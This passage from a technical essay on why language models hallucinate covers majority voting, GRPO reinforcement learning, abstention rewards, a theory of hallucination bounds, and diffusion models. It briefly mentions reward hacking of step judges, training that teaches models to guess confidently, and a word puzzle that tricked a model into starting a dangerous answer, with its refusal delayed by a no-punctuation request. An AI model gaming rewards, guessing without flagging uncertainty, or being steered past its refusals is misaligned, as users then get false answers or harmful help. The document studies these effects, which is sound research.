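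Voting can add to a model's errors as well as remove them. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one with probability *p*. The chance that the majority of *n* votes is right, for odd *n*, is

Σ *C*(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all *k* greater than *n*/2

where *C*(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* votes. With 101 votes, this is about 98% if *p* is 0.6, but only 2% if *p* is 0.4. With more than two possible answers, the right one has to be the most common. Wang and colleagues confirmed the bad case by selecting questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong. The more samples they took, the lower the accuracy.

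Voting therefore removes occasional errors, including those caused by an unlucky first token, but reinforces errors the model usually makes. In Akarlar's Myanmar example, where 3 of 20 answers were correct, a vote would pick the right city only if the wrong answers were split among several other cities.

Wang and colleagues found that the more often an answer appeared among the samples, the more likely it was to be correct. A program could therefore decline to answer when the samples disagree, which would prevent some hallucinations in cases where all the candidates are false. It would not catch a false claim that appears in every sample.

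## Reinforcement learning over multi-step reasoning

A search program compares several continuations every time a model answers, whereas reinforcement learning makes such comparisons during training and stores the result in the model's parameters. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model generates attempts at a problem, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. This trains models to avoid unproductive lines of reasoning and to abandon those they have started. But the usual reward gives credit only for correct answers, so it also trains models to guess when they lack the relevant facts.

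### How the end of an answer trains its beginning

Let *r* be the reward for a whole answer *y* to a question *x*, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The aim, as Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, define it, is to maximise the expected reward *J* over the model's own answers. The policy gradient gives the direction in which to change the parameters:

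∇*J* = E[ *r* · Σₜ ∇ log P(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) ]

Reinforcement learning adjusts token log-probabilities, as teacher forcing does, but for tokens the model generated rather than tokens someone else wrote. The reward for the finished answer multiplies the log-probability term for every token, including the first.

The effect on the first token has a simple form. Let *Q*(*a*) be the model's chance of reaching a correct answer after opening with token *a*, so that *J* = Σ P(*a*) *Q*(*a*). If we count only the effect on the choice of opening, the derivative of *J* with respect to the token's score *z*ₐ is

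∂*J*/∂*z*ₐ = P(*a*) · (*Q*(*a*) − *J*)

Training therefore raises the logits of openings that succeed more often than the model's average and lowers the rest. In an invented example, a model opens with "No" 60% of the time and is then right in 20% of cases. It opens with "Let's check" the other 40% of the time and is then right in 80%. Its average success rate is 44%, and the derivative of that average with respect to each opening's logit is −0.144 for "No" and +0.144 for "Let's check".

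Teacher forcing raises the probability of whichever opening the training text contains, whether or not the model could finish the answer from there. *Q*(*a*) depends on what this particular model can do after the opening. If the model keeps failing to complete a proof from an opening, reinforcement learning will make that opening less likely, even if a mathematician could complete the proof.

This provides some of the regard for the ending that is missing according to the second premise. However, the model doesn't have to foresee the ending while it writes. It can instead learn that writing "Let's check" tends to work on one kind of question, and that habit may not suit another kind.

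### Four attempts at one question

In practice, training programs compare each reward with a baseline. A widely used method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 models, needs no second network. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the program samples a group of *G* attempts at the same question and gives attempt *i* the advantage

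*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the question whether 9677 is prime.

| Opening | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, because" | Not prime | 0 | −1 |
| "No, it equals" | Not prime | 0 | −1 |
| "Let's test small primes" | Prime | 1 | +1 |
| "Let's divide by 3, 7" | Prime | 1 | +1 |

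The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives the last column. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage, so training makes "No" less likely and "Let's" more likely as the first token because of how the attempts ended. A bare "Yes" would also have earned the reward, so if every training question asked about a prime number, the model could learn to write "Yes" without checking.

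The full objective limits the size of each update. Let ρᵢ be the probability of attempt *i* under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. GRPO maximises the average over the group of

min(ρᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) *A*ᵢ) − β · KL

The clip function keeps ρᵢ within a set range, which removes the incentive to push one attempt's probability too far in a single update. The KL term penalises drift from a reference version of the model.

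Giving every token the same credit is crude, because a successful attempt may contain a false step that happened to do no harm. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, show why this often works out over a whole group. Take any feature of an attempt, such as a certain opening or a certain kind of false step. If *n* of the *G* attempts succeed, and the feature appears in *k*⁺ of the successes and *k*⁻ of the failures, the push on it is proportional to

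*k*⁺/*n* − *k*⁻/(*G* − *n*)

If a false step appears in one of four successes and six of twelve failures, the result is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so training makes the step rarer even though one successful attempt contained it. Rejection fine-tuning, an older method, discards the failures and trains the model on the successes with teacher forcing, so the model learns the false step along with the useful ones.

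### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

An alternative is to reward each reasoning step separately, using a second model to judge whether the step is correct. This would show where an attempt went wrong, instead of penalizing every token. DeepSeek tried this and gave it up for three reasons. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, steps are hard to judge, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too expensive at scale. Third, the model in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called reward hacking.

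The same report gives a related reason for preferring GRPO to PPO. PPO's second network has to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. This is difficult in long reasoning because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written, so an early error does not reliably predict a wrong final answer.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding only the result does not ensure that a model's answer depends on its reasoning. It tests this by cutting the reasoning short at different points and measuring how much the predicted answer changes. When the answer does not depend on the reasoning, the model may have settled on it early and written the reasoning to fit it, which is close to the early commitment that reasoning first should prevent.

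### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the growth of "wait"

DeepSeek's clearest experiment was R1-Zero, also described in the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The company applied GRPO directly to the base version of its V3 model, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format, with reasoning before the answer. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and training ran for 10,400 steps.

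On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Voting over 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The ordinary chat version of V3, built from the same base model, scored 39.2%. On the hardest level of another mathematics benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

During training, R1-Zero's reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model checked its work and tried alternatives more often. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. The attempts were also getting longer, so these words may not have become much more frequent per token. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200, which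 may explain part of the rise.

In one example, an intermediate version of the model was solving an equation with nested square roots. It squared both sides, reached a fourth-degree equation, and then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It went back to the original equation and began again. A model that behaves like this can still write text that leads it into error, but the fourth premise, that it will favour a fluent false continuation, describes it less well.

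The finished R1 model, which DeepSeek trained in several further stages, also writes more when problems are harder. On 366 competition problems from 2024, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning for the simple ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest. But R1 still gets stuck in wrong lines of reasoning. It solved 79.8% of AIME problems in one attempt and 90.0% when given 64 attempts, so starting over sometimes solved problems that backtracking within an attempt had not.

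### Habits a model needs beforehand

Reinforcement learning can reinforce backtracking only if the model sometimes backtracks. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with two small open models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Both received the same training on Countdown, which has puzzles such as making 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4, where a solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The models started at a similarly low level, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

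The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning:

- verification, such as working out that 8 × 35 is 280 and noting that this is too high
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that is not working
- setting subgoals
- working backwards from the target

Qwen showed all four habits before training, especially verification and backtracking, while Llama rarely did. Gandhi and colleagues then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that showed chosen habits, and fine-tuned Llama on them before reinforcement learning. With examples of backtracking, Llama improved as much as Qwen. Solutions that ended in wrong answers worked just as well if they showed the habits. Examples padded to the same length with meaningless tokens left Llama at 30–35% accuracy, so extra length alone was not enough.

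Llama could also acquire these habits from ordinary documents. The researchers selected mathematical web pages in which the habits were common and continued Llama's pretraining on them, and Llama again matched Qwen's progress. This fits Tsui's count of correction words in fine-tuning datasets.

Gandhi and colleagues describe two earlier approaches to teaching the same habits by supervised training alone. Some researchers wrote out the full run of a search program as text, including dead ends, and trained models to predict it. A record for the puzzle above might read "30 + 3 = 33, 33 − 4 = 29, but 29 and 25 cannot make 32, so go back". Others trained models on examples of a mistake followed by its correction. Unlike tree of thoughts, which keeps its search outside the model, these methods put the search into the text, so the model has its earlier attempts in context. But they need carefully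 constructed data.

Reasoning models can now write training text that contains checks and revisions. DeepSeek collected 800,000 samples with the help of R1 and used them to fine-tune smaller models by ordinary supervised training, a technique called distillation. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0% for a base model of the same size after over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Teacher forcing can therefore teach a model to check and revise its reasoning if the training text contains examples of this.

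### New abilities or better selection

Yue and colleagues started a dispute about what this training adds. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. At *k* = 256, a problem that a model solves in 1% of attempts has about a 92% chance of counting as solved, since 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.92.

The trained models solved more problems at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them as *k* grew. On one set of university-level mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at *k* = 128. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 school problems that it rarely got right,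 and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

They also measured, on only two problems, how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, and found that the base model was already likely to write them. They concluded that the training selects existing reasoning paths without adding new ones. By contrast, a distilled model beat its base model at every *k*.

In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), Oh, Zeng and colleagues extended the comparison to tasks in which models use tools over several turns. They tested 14 pairs of base and post-trained models on three benchmarks, giving the base models a simple program to help them call tools. With 128 attempts per task, post-training reduced the benefit of further attempts in 36 of the 42 model-benchmark combinations. The table shows the results for Google's Gemma-4-31B on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

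| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeded | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Sometimes succeeded | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never succeeded | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The companies have not fully disclosed how they trained these models. Oh and colleagues also turned off explicit reasoning in the main comparison, so the result may not carry over to models that reason at length.

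In some controlled experiments, reinforcement learning has enabled a model to solve problems that its base model did not. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch to shorten strings of letters by fixed rules, one rule at a time. They then rewarded it for reducing a string to the correct single letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to reduce the harder strings one rule at a time. The base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts, because it had learned to combine several rules into one valid step. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first, but the gains then levelled off, and many of the shortcuts it learned were invalid. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits.

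*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning can build new combinations only from component skills that the model already has. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) finds that having those skills may not be enough. In tests with three small models, some had mastered every component but did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. Adding a modest number of worked examples that combined the skills made the training effective. Qu proposes that the outcome depends on the base model.

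| Single steps | Complete solutions | What reinforcement learning can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Sometimes appear | Make them more frequent |
| Reliable | Almost never appear | Learn new combinations, if some attempts succeed |
| Unreliable | Almost never appear | Little, until other training supplies the missing skills |

GRPO needs some attempts to succeed, because if all the attempts in a group fail, they get the same reward and there is nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model most needs new methods on the problems where this happens, so it has to get some outside help first.

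The dispute has limited importance for hallucination because a user usually sees only one answer. If training raises the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 80%, it removes most of the errors the user would have seen, even if the base model could have found the same answer somewhere in 256 attempts. The shift towards "never succeeded" is more worrying, because when a model fails in the same way every time, comparing its answers no longer helps to detect the error.

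### Recalling facts

Reinforcement learning can improve factual recall, even though it rewards reasoning and adds few facts. R1-Zero correctly answered 30.3% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, compared with 20.1% for its base model. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, found that reasoning models recalled facts better than ordinary instruction-tuned versions in five model families. Prompts that led the ordinary versions through a subject level by level closed most of the gap, so these versions already had much of the knowledge.

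Some of the gain doesn't depend on written reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved recall even when models were told to give only the final answer. When models do reason, *Thinking to Recall* (2026) identifies two benefits. The extra tokens allow more computation, and writing down related facts makes the right one easier to retrieve. But when a model invented any of those related facts, its final answer was less likely to be correct.

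These results suggest that some factual hallucinations are failures to retrieve information stored in the model, and that training can reduce them. However, the SimpleQA scores count only correct answers, so they do not show whether the remaining 70% were false answers or abstentions.

### Why a reward for correct answers encourages guessing

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, guessing is always at least as good as abstaining. For example, a model that does not know a minor poet's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it correctly, while "I don't know" gets no reward.

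GRPO can make a lucky guess very influential. Suppose the model makes a group of 16 attempts, abstaining 15 times and guessing correctly once. The guess has an advantage of about +3.9 and each abstention about −0.26. If all 16 attempts fail, whether by abstaining or by guessing wrongly, there is no update, so training does not discourage the wrong guesses.

In a mathematics problem, the same reward discourages dead ends. The model is more likely to reach a correct result if it opens well and notices its mistakes, so training favours better openings and more backtracking. This requires that the model can reach the right answer by some route. For the birthday question there is no such route, so the reward favours attempts that name a date. A later section covers the related argument that benchmarks also reward guessing.

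### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured this effect with problems that have no answer. They had OpenAI's o3-mini alter competition problems by removing a condition, making it vague or introducing a contradiction. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the altered problems and found that about 87% were properly unanswerable. Every question included an instruction to write "I don't know" if the model being tested did not know the answer.

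In one of the original problems, consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 are written on a blackboard. Someone erases one number, and the average of the rest is 35 7⁄17. The problem asks which number was erased. Without the starting point, it has no single answer. A model trained with standard reinforcement learning assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The invented condition let the model finish, much like the false equations in Countdown.

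The researchers trained four open models with PPO on about 40,000 problems. After standard training, every model abstained less often on unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 30% to 8% on a set of human-written, school-level problems. The researchers then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which the reward was 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for anything else. Each cell in the table gives the result of standard training, followed by the result of the mixed training.

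| Model | Abstention, unanswerable mathematics | Abstention, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, AMC 2023 competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |

Accuracy usually fell less on the other mathematics tests, by at most five percentage points. The smallest model learned to abstain reliably only when 30% or more of the problems were unanswerable. When the share was 50%, some models lost much more accuracy, with Qwen2.5-7B's average falling from about 55% to 45%.

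Changing the reward reversed most of the loss in the larger models, so the guessing cannot have been an unavoidable result of writing from left to right. Shi and colleagues also conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, but the tests do not establish this. Nobody can answer the factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, and all the answerable questions were mathematical. A model that had learned to write "I don't know" to anything outside mathematics would therefore also have scored close to 100%. The mixed training also gave no reward for admitting ignorance when an answer exists, as one does for the poet's birthday.

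### Rewarding abstention and honest confidence

To cover that case, a reward has to treat a wrong answer as worse than no answer. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention *a* and a wrong answer −*w*. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering has the higher expected reward when

*p* > (*a* + *w*) / (1 + *w*)

| Correct | Abstention | Wrong | Answering pays when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
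| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |

The developer can therefore choose how cautious the model is. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" directly controlled the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination across several models and datasets.

GRPO complicates this calculation because it rescales the rewards within each group. *KARL* (2026) found that a reward of 1 or 0 raised accuracy but eliminated abstention, while fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer could make a model abstain on everything. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. With two of each, the rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. If an abstention earned −0.9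 instead of 0, the advantages would be the same. Training therefore pushes hard towards abstention on every such question, whatever the developer intended. Once the model always abstains, all attempts in a group earn the same reward and learning stops.

Newer methods adjust the reward to the question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for documents, estimates how often the model answers each training question correctly. It scales this estimate by a "courage" factor to get *p*\* and sets the basic reward for abstaining at 1 − *p*\*. Abstaining earns 0.2 on a question with *p*\* = 0.8, so the model does better to attempt it, but 0.7 on a question with *p*\* = 0.3. A further adjustment corrects the model when it starts to abstain too often or too rarely. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead measures confidence by the agreement among a group of attempts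 at a question. It beat the fixed three-way reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, though without losing accuracy.

A reward can also depend on the model's stated confidence. In one such scheme, the model gives an answer and a probability *q* that it is right, and receives a reward of *c* − (*q* − *c*)², where *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. If the answer's true chance of being right is *p*, the expected reward is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². A guess with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.04 if the model states 20%, but −0.6 if it states 100%. The model can still guess, but it gets the highest expected reward by stating how uncertain the guess is.

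Long answers need a different measure, because they mix true and false claims. One option is to reward factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true. An answer with 18 true claims and two false ones scores 90%, but an answer with a single true claim scores 100%, so a reward for precision alone would teach a model to write very little. Training therefore also has to reward relevant detail, and the balance between the two rewards determines how many doubtful claims the model will include.

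## Whether models would hallucinate without left-to-right writing

Writing in a different order would not supply the minor poet's missing birthday. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, builds a general theory on cases like this. It argues that fitting a model to text produces errors even if every training text is true, and that the errors persist in finished products because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

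### Writing true statements and recognising them

The proof shows that a language model that is bad at recognising valid texts must also generate invalid ones. It uses a test in which half the texts come from the training data, all of it valid, and half are drawn at random from *E*, the set of plausible errors. Any language model can be used as a classifier for this test by labelling a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors in *E*, and an error otherwise.

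If err_quiz is the share of items the model labels wrongly, and err the probability that it generates an error when it writes, then

err ≥ 2 · err_quiz − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The model can mislabel an item in two ways, and each leads to errors in writing.

- It accepts a false text. It must then give that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it will sometimes write it.
- It rejects a true text. Suppose the model gives all the texts below the threshold the same total probability as the training data does. The valid ones can take up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that, since each has a probability of 1/|*E*| or less. The rest falls on errors.

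Adding the two gives the bound, and the factor of 2 cancels the quiz's fifty-fifty split. The term δ accounts for models that don't satisfy the assumption in the second case. It is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training data give to texts above the threshold, so it measures poor calibration. Ordinary training tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by scaling those probabilities up or down.

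### Birthdays that appear once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Suppose the training text mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of birthdays that appear only once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about 20% of further mentions would be of people whose birthdays are not in the text. The model may well have memorised the 200 birthdays that appear once, but their number indicates how many others are missing from the text.

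Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, *sr*. With *N* training examples and at least |*E*| wrong answers to each question, they prove that with 99% probability

err ≥ *sr* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Each birthday question has 364 wrong answers. With 100 million training examples and a singleton rate of 20%, a well-calibrated model errs on at least 18% of such questions. With only 10,000 examples, the bound falls below zero because its third term alone subtracts about 0.9. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model has an error rate close to the singleton rate, so the bound could not be much higher.

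A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated, because the training text usually gives a date. The theorem therefore applies to base models, which have only been pretrained, and may not apply after later training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database combined with a calculator would never hallucinate if it declined every question it couldn't answer.

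### What the proof assumes about the order of writing

The proof does not use next-token prediction and treats the model only as a probability distribution over whole texts. Kalai and colleagues argue that, statistically, writing one word at a time matters no more for a model than it does for a human speaker. They reject the "tempting" explanation that models hallucinate because they write openings they cannot complete truthfully, such as "Adam Kalai was born on".

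Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this reply leaves out computation, and their bound is only a minimum. Committing to an answer early can still add errors by making a model worse at judging answers in the quiz. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and told to give only the number, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model R1 spelled the word out first and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues classify V3's error as a case of a poor model for the task, but the left-to-right explanation also predicts it, since V3 had to answer before it could count. The two accounts agree on questions like this one but differ on the birthday question.

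### Tests that reward guessing

The second claim is that public benchmarks, like the training rewards covered in the previous section, encourage models to guess. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose that each question state a confidence threshold *t* and that a wrong answer lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so that answering raises a model's expected score only when its confidence is above *t*. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer would lose 9 points.

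Kalai and colleagues argue that existing tests that penalise hallucination have little effect while the main leaderboards reward guessing. They also do not expect web search to solve the problem, because the scoring still favours a guess whenever the search finds nothing.

A harder objection is that benchmarks measure finished models rather than train them. The survey of ten tests shows what the scoring rewards, but not how much developers' pursuit of high scores raises hallucination rates. The closest evidence is from Shi and colleagues, who saw models almost stop abstaining after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" is also crude, as Kalai and colleagues accept. A biography with one wrong date counts as an error, just like one invented throughout.

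### A familiar name with missing facts

Studies of model internals also suggest that a model's knowledge affects whether it hallucinates. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", and it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked it, as a chat assistant, which sport he plays, it apologised and did not name one.

The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default when a user asks something. These features become more active when a name is unfamiliar. Features for familiar people and topics suppress them, so Haiku can answer "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan. When the researchers switched on the familiar-name features for Batkin, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess.

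This mechanism responds to the name, which can be familiar even when the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. The familiar-name features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. But the circuit is only part of the explanation. The researchers had to change the features by large amounts, and activating the unknown-name features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan.

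Early commitment could make this worse. Haiku's reply begins "One notable paper by Andrej Karpathy is", which in effect commits the model to answering before it has retrieved a title. Karpathy has written papers, so the sentence can be completed truthfully, but it is a dead end for a model that cannot recall one. Lindsey and colleagues remark that one would expect a plausible guess once the model has committed to answering.

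In another of their cases, a word puzzle tricked Haiku into starting to answer a dangerous request, and Haiku refused only when it began a new sentence. Asking it to leave out punctuation delayed the refusal. If doubts about facts work the same way, which the researchers did not test, a model would finish writing a false title before it had a good opportunity to withdraw it.

On this account, a hallucination starts with a wrong judgement about what information the model has, and writing from left to right helps it continue. A different order of writing would remove that help but not the initial error.

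### How a masked diffusion model writes

Masked diffusion language models make it possible to test this. In training, a program replaces a random share of a text's tokens with a blank symbol called a mask, and the model predicts all the missing tokens from those that remain on either side. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) describes how such a model then writes:

1. The program places a row of masks after the prompt.
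2. The model predicts a token for every mask.
3. The program keeps the predictions in which the model is most confident, up to a set number.
4. It leaves the other positions masked and returns to step 2, until no masks remain.

A model that can fill in tokens in any order could answer whether 9677 is prime by writing the divisions first and the opening "Yes" or "No" last. But in the basic version of such a model, a token can't be changed once the program has kept it, so the first premise of the left-to-right explanation still holds.

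Several newer versions can revise tokens they have already placed. Some do this by masking those tokens again, which requires a way to choose which ones. *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction* (2025) describes the weaknesses of earlier ways of choosing. Some methods choose at random. Another uses the model's confidence when it placed the token, and so ignores everything written since. A third uses the probability the model now assigns to the visible token, which it was not trained to estimate. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) instead trains one model both to fill masks and to correct its own completed drafts. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) trains a model to replace a wrong token directly, without masking it first.

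Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger model that can also revise. DiffusionGemma starts from 256 random tokens instead of masks and improves the whole block over about 12 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) explains that later tokens in the block can influence earlier ones, and that the model can revise any of them. Once a block is finished, the model can't change it, just as a left-to-right model can't change what it has already written.

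One of Google DeepMind's examples compares Gemma 4, which writes left to right, with DiffusionGemma, which the company made from it. The prompt asked for the value of 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9², with the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the steps, reached −25 and added a correction. DiffusionGemma's leading answer was also −1 at first, but it changed to −15 and then −25 as the working below took shape, so the user would have seen only the right answer. This is a single selected example with reasoning mode off, and letting Gemma 4 reason first would also have removed the need to guess.

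### Filling in the path-star route backwards

The path-star task, in which a model must choose the one arm of a star that leads to a goal, is well suited to models that don't have to write left to right. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* compares small diffusion and left-to-right models built on the same transformer and trained on up to 50 million new maps.

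The diffusion models filled in the route from the goal back to the centre, so finding each node took only one lookup. On a map with junctions at both ends and a known node in the middle, they started in the middle and worked outwards. Left-to-right models also learned most of the maps, as long as training made them predict the map as well as the route. But they needed far more examples, and the gap widened as the maps grew.

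When the researchers asked for only the first node, both kinds of model needed similar amounts of data. The researchers conclude that the diffusion models had found an order of writing that did not require them to look ahead, and had not learned that skill.

The advantage also has practical limits. When the program filled in four nodes at a time on a map with two arms of 20 nodes, accuracy per node fell from almost 100% to 76%. When it split the route into two blocks, the model wrote the first block forwards, because the goal was not yet in view. A model like DiffusionGemma, which writes in blocks, would face the same limit in a long answer.

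### Do diffusion models hallucinate less?

Guo and Tan (2026) made the most direct comparison between diffusion and left-to-right models in *Lost in Diffusion*. They paired LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B, which has a similar design and size, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, whose parameters Dream started from. They asked the models to answer 5,000 short questions drawn from Wikipedia, write 250 long answers and describe 2,000 invented species and medicines.

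| Model | Order of writing | Wrong, among short answers attempted | Supported claims in long answers | Invented things treated as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | Left to right | 85.9% | 40.8% | 73.4% |
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 95.1% | 27.1% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Left to right | 89.1% | 37.6% | 94.1% |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 92.5% | 34.5% | 98.5% |

The diffusion model did worse in every comparison, but the test put it at a disadvantage. Neither LLaDA nor Dream could revise a token after placing it, and neither had trained on blocks as long as the 1,024 tokens used for the long answers. In practice, LLaDA filled in its text mostly from left to right. LLaDA and LLaMA were also trained on different data, and the further training that turned Qwen into Dream may have damaged some of its knowledge. More rounds improved Dream's long answers but left LLaDA's unchanged.

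These were base models. Results were mixed for versions tuned to follow instructions. LLaDA2.0-mini treated 39% of invented things as real, compared with 80% for Ling-mini-2.0, the left-to-right model it came from. But the two were wrong about equally often on the short questions they attempted (89.9% and 90.6%). LLaDA2.0-mini relied heavily on a few stock phrases when declining to answer, so its fine-tuning may explain the gap on invented things better than its order of writing.

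Like left-to-right models, diffusion models can commit to text too early, but they can do so at any position. Dream sometimes placed a stray number or programming keyword far ahead, then filled the gap with text leading up to it, which led the answer off topic. Guo and Tan found this in 58% of the broken Dream outputs they labelled.

Testing one model in both orders avoids differences in knowledge between models. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this with Dimple, a diffusion model that describes images. With its usual decoding, 19.6% of the objects Dimple mentioned were not in the picture, compared with 16.2% when it wrote in a left-to-right style. Its language errors also fell, from 13.8% to 2.0%, so the usual decoding may simply have worked badly. Diffusion models can evidently have low rates, since another one, Dream-VL, had the lowest of all the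 models tested at 11.7%, compared with 14.0% for the left-to-right Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

DiffusionGemma can also write in both orders. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, it scored 69.1% by diffusion and 84.2% from left to right, while the original Gemma 4 scored 88.3%. Google DeepMind attributes the gap between DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 partly to the conversion training, which was short and emphasized speed. AIME scores do not measure hallucination. On about 30 factual prompts, *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026) found DiffusionGemma correct 93–96% of the time and Gemma 4 96.7%, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few prompts.

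If left-to-right writing were the main cause of hallucination, even imperfect diffusion models should show some consistent improvement on factual questions, but they do not. These results weaken the claim that it is the main cause without refuting it, because a model that cannot revise its tokens is a poor test of what revision could achieve.

### Scoring whole answers

LeCun proposes changing more than the order of writing. In the podcast interview, he described a system with an energy function, which scores how badly a candidate answer fits the question. The system would adjust an internal representation of the whole answer until the energy was as low as possible, and only then put it into words. The representations would come from a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict an abstract description of a missing part of its input instead of the exact content.

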